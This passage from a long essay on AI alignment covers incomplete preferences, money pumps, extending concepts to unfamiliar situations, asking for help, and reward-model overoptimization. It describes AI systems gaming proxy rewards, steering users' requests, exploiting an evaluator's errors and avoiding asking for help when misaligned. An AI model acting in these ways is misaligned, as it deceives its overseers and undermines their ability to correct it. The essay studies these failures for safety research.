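All three functions rate her usual jam at least as highly as the synthetic one, so a system can rank those two even though she has never come across a synthetic jam. The functions order the synthetic jam and the unhealthy one differently, so the system leaves that pair unranked. If it added the functions together, as Armstrong's method would, it would rank the unhealthy jam higher by 5 to 4. That ranking depends on weighting the three functions equally, which nothing in her purchases supports.

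But someone has to choose which functions go in the set. Consider a function that gives 3 points to any natural jam and 5 to any jam that is healthy but not natural. It fits her past purchases just as well, and it rates the synthetic jam above her usual one. If we add it to the set, the system can no longer rank those two jams. If we add every function that fits her purchases, the system can't rank anything that her purchases don't already settle. Choosing the set therefore requires assumptions about how her preferences extend, but these can be weaker than those needed to pick one function.

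Real people do seem to have gaps of this kind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments that found incomplete preferences. It also describes someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A system that assigned each option a number could steer her towards one of them before she had formed a view.

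### Can someone exploit the gaps?

The main argument against incomplete preferences is that others could exploit people who have them. It grew out of an older argument against cyclic preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she wants. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then pays again to get B, and again to get back to A. A dealer can repeat this for as long as she has money, so philosophers call her a money pump.

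Someone with a gap in her preferences can end up worse off even if her choices never form a cycle. Suppose Mrs X can't compare running a company with entering a convent. Adding a £1,000 bonus to the company job is too small a change to settle the comparison, though she prefers the job with the bonus to the job without it. She starts with an offer of the job with the bonus.

1. Someone offers her the convent instead. She doesn't prefer what she has, so she may accept.
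2. Someone then offers her the company without the bonus. Again she doesn't prefer what she has, so she may accept.

She has given up £1,000 for nothing. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses an argument of this kind to defend completeness and then derives the other axioms of expected utility with its help. If he is right, a rational system would have to fill the gaps in its preferences, which would support Armstrong's claim that events push agents towards a utility function.

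According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that an agent can avoid the loss if it never accepts something worse than an option it previously turned down. Sami Petersen made this a formal rule of choice and showed that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. Mrs X may still take the convent in step 1, but in step 2 she must refuse the company without the bonus, because she has already turned down the company with the bonus.

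The rule makes Mrs X's choices depend on her past. A second woman could have the same preferences but start with the convent and never have heard of the bonus. The rule allows her to accept the company in step 2 but forbids Mrs X to do so, although they face the same choice with the same possible futures. Gustafsson relies on a principle that rules this out. Defenders of incomplete preferences can reply that the dependence is harmless, since it only stops Mrs X from doing worse than she could have done. An AI following the rule would also have to keep a record of the options it had turned down and pass that record on to any copy or successor.

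*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) accepts Thornley's reply. It notes that many decision theorists don't require a rational agent to have complete preferences, as long as those preferences could be extended into a coherent, complete ranking. It adds that many utility functions would take an impractical amount of computation to maximise consistently, so even a very capable AI might not do it.

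If so, money pumps don't force anyone to fill every gap, which weakens Armstrong's stability argument but doesn't defeat it. Mrs X can protect her £1,000 with Petersen's rule and still come to prefer the convent after a persuasive conversation. An AI with gaps in its preferences might likewise change its goals for reasons unrelated to losing money.

### Ranking propositions instead of worlds

In the theories so far, people rank outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in which people instead rank propositions, such as "I eat sushi tonight". Abram Demski recommends their approach in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), a post that began as a thought about Armstrong's proposal.

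Demski argues against what he calls "reductive utility", the view that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe and a utility function is a computable rule that gives each world a number. Under this view, if someone cares about beauty or consciousness, their utility function must contain a detector that can find it in any arrangement of particles. This requirement made Dai's preference for positive conscious experiences hard to extend.

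In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, each proposition has a probability and a desirability. If A and B can't both be true, then

des(A or B) = (P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Suppose Mrs X thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she will eat sushi with a friend tonight, which has a desirability of 10, and a 30 per cent chance that she will eat it alone, which has a desirability of 5. The desirability of eating sushi tonight is then (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 5) / 0.5 = 7. The calculation starts from propositions she already understands, so she doesn't need a way to identify friendship in arbitrary arrangements of particles.

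The formula also shows how to handle features Mrs X left open, such as whether the rice is conscious. Suppose eating conscious rice would have a desirability of −1,000, but she thinks the chance that tonight's rice is conscious is only one in a million. This possibility lowers the desirability of sushi by about 0.001, so she can ignore it. But if an AI could make conscious rice, the possibility might become likely, and the AI would need to know how bad eating it would be. Mrs X probably couldn't give a number for that.

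Demski gives an example of a preference that reductive utility can't handle. An agent gets 10 points if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program could compute the utility of a world by checking each day for a press, but in a world without one it would check forever and never give an answer. An agent that evaluates propositions only needs to estimate the probability that it will ever press the button. If its estimate is 90 per cent, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and it can lower that estimate with each day that passes without a press.

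A reviewer of the post agreed that describing the world is a real problem, but thought that Jeffrey and Bolker offer at most a hint of a solution. Someone would still have to specify the language of the propositions and how their desirability changes as the agent learns more. The reviewer also doubted that switching to propositions makes uncomputable preferences manageable. If a randomly chosen computer program controls the button, no algorithm can compute the probability that the program ever presses it.

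The new domain is also larger than the old one. The twenty yes/no features described earlier gave 1,048,576 possible worlds. Each proposition corresponds to a set of those worlds, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ propositions, a number with 315,653 digits. Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms require an even larger domain, because they assume every proposition can be divided into more detailed ones without end. Their standard theory also assumes the person can rank all the propositions she considers possible.

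The formula fills in many of these rankings from others, but only once the agent has values for the more detailed propositions, so the theory still needs completeness. Its advantage is that it starts with the sort of thing people have views about. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. Armstrong's partial preferences are close to this, since they compare sets of states and leave most properties open. A system could combine them with Aumann's approach by ranking the propositions that Mrs X has judged, along with whatever follows from those judgements, and leaving the rest unranked.

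### Systems with a limited job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would avoid the need for a complete ranking by limiting each AI system's purpose. They think people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other when the task is narrow, such as price against quality when shopping or time against comfort when travelling. A reward function can represent such preferences well enough, and a system with a limited job will do limited damage if it learns the wrong reward function.

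They don't think a reward function suits a general assistant that works for someone across many parts of her life. She may have no fixed rate for trading success at work against time with her children, and the right behaviour in one role may be wrong in another. She may also want the assistant to respect a promise, which a reward that depends only on the current state can't easily capture unless the description of the state includes the promise.

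Giving the assistant a separate reward function for each task isn't enough to make its preferences incomplete. Suppose it gets 10 points for a shopping list and 6 for a travel plan, and it tries to get as many points as possible over the day. Its total score still ranks every possible day, and it has a reason to steer its user away from travel and towards shopping, just as the gardener had a reason to encourage people to want lawns.

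Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose leaving gaps in the assistant's preferences, adapting Thornley's idea for designing AI systems that don't resist being switched off. If the user asked for a shopping list at nine and a travel plan at noon, the assistant would have a complete ranking of the ways that day could go. But it would have no preference between that day and one with different requests, so it would have no reason to influence what the user asks for. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.

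They would align broad assistants with standards for what a good assistant does, agreed by the people the assistant affects, rather than with the user's preferences. This would be a large change from common practice. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 87 per cent relied on maximising utility, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. The papers date from 2016 to 2024 and cite at least one of four influential works, most of which are about training AI on human feedback. Such training involves maximising a reward, so the figures may overstate how common the approach is in alignment research as a whole.

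Limiting a system's role shrinks the set of outcomes it has to rank. A travel assistant never needs to know how Mrs X feels about conscious plants. But people would also have to extend the standards for a good general assistant to new cases. We know roughly what a good assistant does when asked for help with a letter, but much less about what it should do when asked to design a new kind of mind, and the people setting the standards may disagree or have no view.

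Armstrong grants that people can put off many of these problems by keeping an AI contained and using their own judgement to decide what to ask of it, but he argues that they can't do so indefinitely if AI comes to determine most of humanity's future, because whatever the AI does will then amount to an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that if people coordinate to give powerful systems only limited jobs, nobody may ever need to build gaps into an AI's preferences on purpose. In that case, the people who assign the jobs would still make the largest choices, and their preferences also have gaps.

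## What should an AI do in situations outside the set?

Even if its job is narrow, an AI that redesigns a city will come across options that its users have no settled view on. It could avoid these options, extend people's familiar concepts to cover them, or ask people what they want. Designers could also build it not to search through strange options.

### Staying away

Armstrong calls a situation morally distant if it is so unlike ours that the usual connotations of moral concepts no longer go together. He thinks ancient China is more morally distant from us than *Star Wars* is. A future with spaceships and today's morality would hardly be distant.

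The main example in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* is a race of willing slaves. Slavery normally involves people who want to be free, so the concept loses part of its meaning. Some of our preferences still apply, since we would not want to be slaves ourselves. It also seems clear that there is no point in freeing beings who enjoy serving. It is less clear whether we should change them to make them want freedom, or whether changing them subtly would be any better than doing so by force.

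Armstrong separates the question of how to treat such a race from whether to create one. He thinks there is a prima facie case against creating it, because robots without consciousness could do the same work. Similarly, he would prefer vat-grown meat to the animal in Douglas Adams's fiction that invites diners to eat it.

His rule is that a situation gets an automatic penalty when the web of connotations of a strong preference no longer holds together, and the AI should at first treat that situation as bad. He also expects people's judgements about such situations to carry less weight than usual, because the preferences behind them have lost some of the connotations that made them strong. He would apply similar reasoning to a world where imperfect computer copies have replaced people. Human flourishing may have vanished from that world, so an AI should avoid it instead of working out which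 human preferences still apply there.

Other considerations can overcome the penalty. Armstrong says the old web of connotations around sexuality has already fallen apart. Someone with a meta-preference for trusting her own reflection on such matters might be perfectly happy with the result.

### Why uncertain estimates favour familiar options

A commenter thought the rule was "more of a theorem than an axiom". An AI that picks whatever it judges best will bring about a situation it badly overrates, whereas underrating a situation only makes it miss an opportunity. So when it is unsure how good a situation is, it should guess low.

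Suppose an AI compares a familiar option, which it knows to be worth 2, with 1,000 distant ones. The true values of the distant options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The AI estimates each distant option's value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best estimate will be about 3.6. But real differences between the options account for only a fifth of the estimates' variance (0.25 out of 1.25). The option with the best estimate is therefore worth only about a fifth of 3.6 on average, or 0.7, and an AI that trusts its estimates gives up 2 to get it.

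A Bayesian AI would correct for this by multiplying every distant estimate by 0.2 before comparing it with the familiar option, which statisticians call shrinkage. It would then value the best distant option at 0.7 and choose the familiar one without needing a separate rule. The commenter likewise argued that the rule is unnecessary if the AI keeps track of a probability distribution instead of a single estimate. Armstrong promised to think about it, and when someone asked four years later whether he agreed, he said he believed he did.

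Unlike a fixed penalty, shrinkage also adjusts to the case. If the true values had a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would be about 4.6, and the option's expected value would be half of that, 2.3, so the AI should take it. Subtracting a penalty of 2 from the highest estimate happens to give the right choice in both cases. With a penalty of 1, the AI would wrongly take the distant option in the first case, and with a penalty of 3 it would wrongly reject it in the second.

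But shrinkage is only as good as the AI's model of its own errors. Suppose the AI believes that the standard deviation of its errors is 0.25 when it is really 1. It will multiply its estimates by 0.8, value the best distant option at 2.9, and choose it. The AI might notice that its estimates are twice as spread out as they should be, but it couldn't tell from this whether its errors are larger than it thought or the options are more varied. To find out, it would need to learn the true values of some distant options, and where people's preferences are undefined, there may be no true value to learn.

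A single large mistake can also make the correction fail. If the AI overrates one worthless option by 15 points, shrinkage cuts the estimate to 3, which is still higher than 2. The more options an AI searches, the more likely it is to run into such a mistake. A separate rule could therefore still be useful in case the error model is wrong. But if an AI has already shrunk its estimates correctly, adding a penalty would count the same uncertainty twice.

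### Three objections to avoidance

The rule favours the status quo, as Armstrong admits. One commenter tested it with the "reversal heuristic", which means considering whether we would undo a change if it had already happened. We might refuse to turn our world into one where people's desires fit together and everyone is happier than we are, but nobody can conceive of liberty or prestige. If we found such a world, we might also refuse to make its people more like us. Refusing both changes suggests that we favour whatever exists. The commenter found these cases ambiguous and at first thought some bias towards the status quo was justified, but later admitted to being confused about it.

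Armstrong replied that we can prefer a willing slave race not to exist without wanting to change one that already exists. He also defines preferences for one person at one time, so replacing her current values counts as a loss from her perspective. The commenter worried that this would permit only changes that make nothing worse by current standards. Armstrong answered that he fixes only the values, so an AI can still sacrifice some of them for larger gains in others.

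This is a good defence of the rule as part of a definition of Mrs X's preferences, but it doesn't show that her preferences deserve this protection, since people in the other world could defend theirs in the same way. The bias also does most harm where current values are bad. A man in 1850 might have thought marriage meant a husband who commands and a wife who obeys. A marriage of equals would break that web of connotations, so an AI serving him would begin by penalising it. Only some other preference of his, for equality or for being guided by reflection, would outweigh the penalty.

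The rule can also override the person's own wishes. Armstrong accepts that it adds a meta-preference she might not hold, but he intends it mainly for situations on which she has no other view. But he also expects her views on distant situations to count for little. Suppose Mrs X would like to live as a computer program, and her wish would have a weight of 3 if it concerned something familiar. If the AI cuts the weight to 1 because "living" has lost some of its connotations, and then subtracts a penalty of 2, it will steer her away from something she wants. Her meta-preferences could prevent this. Armstrong, for example, has strong meta-preferences for accepting some changes to the human condition that would worry him at first. But someone who likes the idea of a strange future, and has never considered how an AI should treat such ideas, has less protection.

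An AI sometimes can't avoid unfamiliar situations. In the comments on one of his posts, Charlie Steiner said he wouldn't trust his own evaluations in weird situations, especially ones that somebody had chosen to make his evaluations go wrong. He would want a trustworthy AI to look at those situations and avoid them. A commenter agreed about situations chosen to mislead, but replied that every option may be unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and we want AI systems to invent new technologies.

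Armstrong's version of the rule partly meets this objection because it penalises moral ambiguity rather than novelty. A new battery breaks no moral concept, so it incurs no penalty. But if every available option breaks one and gets the same penalty, the penalties cancel out and the AI is back to comparing its unreliable estimates. It then needs a way to work out what people's concepts mean in the new situation.

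### Extending the concepts

Since 2020, Armstrong has used the term "model splintering" for the way the features that define a concept, moral or not, can stop occurring together in new conditions. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain followed soon after. A police AI with this definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors have since redefined death by the state of the brain, and they would have to change the definition again if they learned to repair dead brains.

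Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong said that some concepts have one natural successor and others have several. Temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. His favourite moral example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He thinks one can trace a fairly straight line between them, though the statement's authors didn't intend that result.

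An AI could start by generating several candidate meanings. Armstrong described a system that learns to tell happy faces from sad ones, from pictures where every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every non-smiling face has "sad". The system could tell them apart by the expression or by the word. Given a smiling face marked "sad", it should produce both candidates instead of silently keeping one.

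There could be far more than two ways to classify the same examples. For example, in images that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a system could classify the images equally well by the upper left curve of one zero. Armstrong's team found that unlabelled examples help the system choose useful features. If it then sees many images with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can vary separately and are useful to treat as separate features. So an AI can learn which distinctions matter in a new environment before anyone tells it which of those features people care about.

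*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested a method of this kind in a simple video game. An ordinary agent was first trained on 100,000 levels in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end. When tested on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, it mostly kept running right. The ambiguity is the same as in the jam example, because "get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards in training.

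Their own agent, ACE, explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produced two hypotheses about its goal. One version, called prudent, pursued the average of the two. For the other version, a person saw one picture for each hypothesis and chose the one showing the right goal.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among moves to the right | 55.50% |
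| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent did less than 4 percentage points better than moving randomly to the right, probably because it had learned to avoid monsters and holes. ACE did 10 points better than random without help and 16 points better with a single human choice. The researchers also saw ACE turn back for a coin that the ordinary agent ignored.

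They conclude that the problem is solvable, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one game with two candidate goals. ACE is also a proprietary algorithm, so others can't easily check how much its design depends on this game. Averaging works unusually well in CoinRun because an agent can often collect the coin and then run to the right.

An AI could do something similar for Mrs X's preference for company. If it doesn't know whether artificial friends count, it can arrange for her to see her human friends, which satisfies both meanings of "company". This approach doesn't work for creating the willing slave race. If creating the race is wrong under one extension of "slavery" and acceptable under another, no way of creating it satisfies both, and the average depends on how the AI weights them.

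Armstrong has pursued this work since 2022 at Aligned AI, a company he founded in Oxford with Rebecca Gorman. Kahn reported in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* (2023) that the company had raised $730,000 and applied for a patent on ACE. Armstrong told him that the agent made good progress with half of the 50 examples, and that the company wanted a system that would find the right goal the first time it met a new situation. An AI would need this ability in distant situations, since it can't try out fifty redesigned civilisations before choosing one. Aligned AI's other products were more conventional. They included tools for measuring and reducing gender bias in language models and a filter against attempts to get round ChatGPT's safeguards, according to company text in Silicon Canals' *Aligned AI's breakthrough enables AI systems to "think" in human-like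 concepts*.

Armstrong told AXRP that no theory shows concept extrapolation must work or must fail, and that he could easily construct examples of both. It fails where there are too many possible extensions and a wrong choice would do too much harm.

### Asking people

Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at Berkeley, thinks training data can't resolve some ambiguities. He gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and later finds a vase there. Its training doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that the robot should notice that the situation is unfamiliar, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives.

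An agent can't always learn by trying things out. Plaut imagines an agent that gets only one chance to choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to none. Without further information, no learning method can guarantee that it chooses well, but a mentor could show it which action to take.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that an agent with a mentor can avoid such mistakes while asking for help less and less often. The agent's regret is how much less reward it is expected to collect than the mentor would. The paper's algorithm keeps both the regret and the number of questions sublinear in time, meaning that both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The agent would therefore do nearly as well as the mentor in the long run. If the number of questions grew with the square root of the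 number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps but only 1,000 in its first million.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- A mentor is available whenever the agent asks, and shows it what to do.
- The agent can transfer what it has learned between similar situations, more reliably the more similar they are.
- It can measure exactly how similar two situations are.
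- What it has to learn is not too complex, in a technical sense that is standard in learning theory.

Plaut says that measuring similarity exactly is unrealistic. For preferences, it is also hard to say what the AI should measure. An evening with artificial friends might look just like an evening with human ones, so an AI that compares appearances will find nothing unfamiliar and won't ask. If it compares which guests are conscious, it will find the two evenings very different. The AI therefore needs to know which differences matter to Mrs X before it can tell when to ask her. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) similarly notes that an agent allowed to ask for help also needs a way to decide when to ask.

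Plaut and his collaborators tested several ways for an agent to decide when to ask for help in CoinRun. When the agent asked, a mentor who knew the real goal took over for the rest of the level. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked when it had no strongly favoured next move, and in the other, it asked at random with a fixed probability at each step. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut suspects that researchers designed those methods to detect more obvious changes than a small coin in a new place.

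Asking at random did well partly because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm. An agent stuck at the right-hand wall keeps taking steps, so it will eventually ask. If reaching the wall killed the agent, it would often die before asking.

A mentor may not be available, so Plaut has also studied agents that can decline to act. He and Liaw proved that an agent can learn when to act by exploring cautiously outwards from familiar situations, provided that it always has a safe fallback and that its rewards never change too suddenly as situations become less familiar. In another project, he and his collaborators gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as web browsers. Telling the models to quit in specified risky circumstances raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered their helpfulness by 0.03. Those instructions also reminded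 the models to be careful, so the gain may not have come from quitting. An AI in charge of a power station or a city may also have no safe way to quit.

The harder problem is that the theorem by Plaut and colleagues takes the mentor's behaviour as the standard. A surgeon supervising a robot usually knows more than it does about what to do next, but Mrs X may know no more than the AI about whether artificial friends would satisfy her. If she forms her answer only when asked, the AI can match it perfectly and still learn nothing about what she already wanted. It could also influence her answer through its choice of question, as the gardening AI did.

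Plaut acknowledges that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking. He intends asking to be part of training, in which designers make the agent uncertain about its objective so that it has a reason to seek information. That reason disappears if the agent's goal becomes whatever it hears, as with the agent evenly split between cakes and deaths. So asking works best when designers also prevent the agent from influencing what it learns.

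### Not looking for mistakes

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, questions why an AI should need correct values for every situation. He thinks the demand comes from imagining an AI that scores all possible plans and carries out the highest-scoring one. However good the scoring rule is, such a search will find its errors, much as Dai feared an AI would find the errors in human judgement. On this view, it would be risky for Armstrong to give an AI a synthesised utility function to maximise.

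Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about how highly she would rate his plans or about working hard. If he cares about her rating, he will look for weaknesses in her judgement as he gets cleverer. He might spend time near a gym teacher she is attracted to, because that subtly improves her rating. Eventually he might find a sequence of scribbles that leads her to rate a plan at 10 million when she usually gives 8 or 9. If he cares about work itself, he has no reason to look for the scribbles, since they don't involve work.

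Turner treats a value as an influence on decisions that is active only in some circumstances. He describes a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this beforehand, his kindness will lead him to stay away and try to change. His kindness doesn't have to work in the house, as long as it guides his decision about whether to go. Similarly, an AI that wanted to make diamonds would predict that fooling itself about what counts as a diamond wouldn't produce any, so it would avoid doing so. It would arrive at something like Armstrong's avoidance rule on its own.

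Considering fewer plans also helps. With the errors from the earlier example, an AI that chooses the best-looking of three distant options overrates it by 0.76 on average. The figure rises to 2.90 with 1,000 options and 4.35 with a million. Turner grants that nobody can avoid such mistakes entirely, but he doesn't expect them to be fatal when he chooses between three research projects.

Rohin Shah's main reply is that this moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, because somebody has to instil the values and that process can go slightly wrong. The mother might end up with a son who values challenging work and takes harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Trainers who want an AI to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds or pretty, transparent rocks, and it might later fill the universe with clear quartz. The AI would be pursuing the wrong thing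 very competently, not exploiting an error in its values, because from its own point of view there is no error.

Shah also doubts that considering only two or three plans makes an AI safe. Those plans don't appear at random, so we have to ask how the AI came up with them. If it generates only plans that long training has favoured, the training has already done much of the searching. Plans that closely resemble ones people have tried would be safer, but he expects people will eventually want very novel plans too.

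Turner answered that small faults in a value matter much less than small faults in a score that an AI is trying to maximise. For example, a person who stops salivating at the word "candy" still likes candy. Shah agreed that values needn't be perfect, but he worried about values aimed at something else, such as quartz, and weakening one part of a healthy value doesn't test for that.

Both points seem right, but they concern different failures. Turner gives a good reason not to build an AI that searches every possible world for the highest score, which removes much of the need to define Mrs X's preferences over all of them. But an AI with roughly the right values can still reach a situation where those values don't settle what to do. Shah imagines a diamond-making AI that discovers a process using less energy but leaving impurities in the stones. The AI wants to make diamonds and isn't trying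 to fool itself, but it doesn't know how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond.

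## Does keeping to familiar situations work in machine learning?

Shah's diamond-making AI is imaginary, but researchers have measured what happens when real systems move away from the examples they learned from, and have proved some limits on the resulting harm. None of this work tests Armstrong's definition of preferences. A test would have to check whether people's judgements in reasonable situations come closer to what they want than their judgements in unreasonable ones. In the closest experiments, researchers choose in advance a "true" reward function that covers every case, then restrict the questions an AI asks or the behaviour it may adopt. The results therefore help answer the narrower question of whether an AI with an imperfect idea of its goal does better by staying close to what it knows.

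### Questions about invented situations

An AI can learn people's preferences about unfamiliar cases before it meets any by asking about cases it has made up. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem. Suppose an AI has only seen cases where one track is empty, or where fewer people stand on the trolley's current track than on the other. Someone who wants to save the most lives and someone who refuses to send a trolley towards anybody would agree about all of these. They disagree only when the current track holds more people and the other track isn't empty, so the AI should ask about a case like that.

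Their method, ReQueST, has three steps:

1. The AI explores at random and learns a model of which events are likely to follow which.
2. It uses the model to invent short sequences of events. A user labels each event as good, neutral or unsafe, and the AI trains several neural networks to predict the labels.
3. Once the predictions settle down, the AI plans its actions to earn the predicted reward.

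To choose which sequence τ to show the user, the AI maximises

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ).

J(τ) measures how informative a label for the sequence τ would be, p(τ) is the probability of the sequence according to the AI's model, and λ sets the weight given to realism. The AI uses four versions of J, which respectively favour sequences on which its networks disagree, sequences it expects to be very good (in case it overrates them), sequences it expects to be dangerous, and sequences unlike any it has already asked about.

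Reddy and colleagues tried this on three tasks, with a program standing in for the user. In one task, the AI had to find a goal on a map that also contained a trap. It trained from the corner furthest from the trap and was then tested from the opposite corner. An AI that asked only about places it had reached never learned about the trap and failed in 75 per cent of its test runs. ReQueST, which could ask about any point on the map, learned to recognise every unsafe place without visiting one, and its agent stayed out of the trap.

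The researchers then varied λ to see what happens when the questions become less realistic:

| Task | Difference between training and test | Best setting for realism |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Digits 5 to 9 in training, 0 to 4 in the test | Intermediate |
| Finding the goal on the map | Starts from the opposite corner | None |
| Driving in a car-racing game | None | As much as possible |

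Relaxing realism helped most on the map, but the researchers had designed that task so that unrealistic questions would succeed and realistic ones would fail. The result for digits is also weaker than it looks, because the model that generated the images had already been trained on all ten digits. In car racing, unrealistic questions made the AI perform worse. Even with a heavy weight on realism, the driving sequences were incomprehensible until the researchers started each one from a real moment in the game. When they tested the digit and map systems under training conditions, ReQueST did no better than ordinary questions and sometimes did worse. Unrealistic questions therefore seem worth asking only if the AI will face situations unlike those in its training.

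The parameter λ limits what a question is about, whereas Armstrong limits only the circumstances in which a person answers, so he would accept very strange questions. The experiments suggest that people may not be able to make sense of such questions, but can't show how people would cope with them, because a program supplied the labels. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that users may be unable to judge behaviour in complex, long-running tasks such as managing a public transit system.

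### Where a learned reward stops working

Plaut illustrates distributional shift with a 2018 study in which neural networks learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and then did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Reward models, which predict what people will like, have the same weakness. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons a reward model learned from, it may give higher scores to length itself, and a language model that maximises those scores will then write answers far longer than anyone wants.

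The usual precaution is to penalise the language model for departing from a reference policy, typically the same model before this stage of training. Trainers then maximise

predicted reward − c × KL,

where c sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. To calculate KL, we take each answer the new policy might give, divide its probability by its probability under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average over the new policy's answers. If the new policy draws only from a set of answers that the reference policy gives a tenth of the time, and keeps their relative frequencies, KL is log 10, or about 2.3.

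*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is an early study that measured what happens as KL grows. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

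One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy rates highest. The gold score then followed the curve

R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL.

α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, return to its starting point when d is 5, and then keep falling. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at n up to 1,000 (a KL of about 6), and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000 (a KL of about 10). Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

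If the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, like the AI's errors about distant options in the shrinkage example, the gold score would grow more slowly than the proxy score but would never drop. Gao and colleagues think the gold score dropped mainly because the answers had moved outside the proxy's training data.

Their test of the penalty was discouraging. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning let the language model reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the reference policy, but not a higher gold score. The penalty had essentially the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. They also say that their experiments leave out any gap between the labels people give and what those people actually want, and cite Armstrong and Mindermann on this gap.

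### Do such penalties still suffice?

The problem also occurs in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward.

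Whether a penalty can help depends on how large the reward model's worst errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows, a policy can earn a very high predicted reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and no gain in true reward. Suppose the reference policy produces a particular nonsense answer once in a million answers, and the trained policy produces it once in a thousand. The KL divergence is only about 0.006. If the reward model overrates the nonsense by a million points, the average predicted reward rises by about 1,000, though the answers are no better.

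This trick gains little when the errors are light-tailed. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-million answer is overrated by about 4.8 points, and giving it once in a thousand answers adds only 0.005 to the average. The penalty can then work if the errors are also independent of the true reward, but it may still fail if they aren't. *Catastrophic Goodhart* concludes that the penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

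Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far from the reference policy a given amount of data allows an AI to go. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Someone compares M pairs of answers, and each answer has a probability p of suiting any particular prompt. If the AI may depart from the reference policy by a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

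gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

So either the permitted divergence or the data limits the gain. With p = 0.01 and 1,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is about 3. Raising the permitted divergence K above 3 then leaves the limit at 2.5σ but gives the AI more room to exploit the proxy's errors. A million comparisons, a thousand times as many, raise the limit to only 4.5σ, which is less than twice as high.

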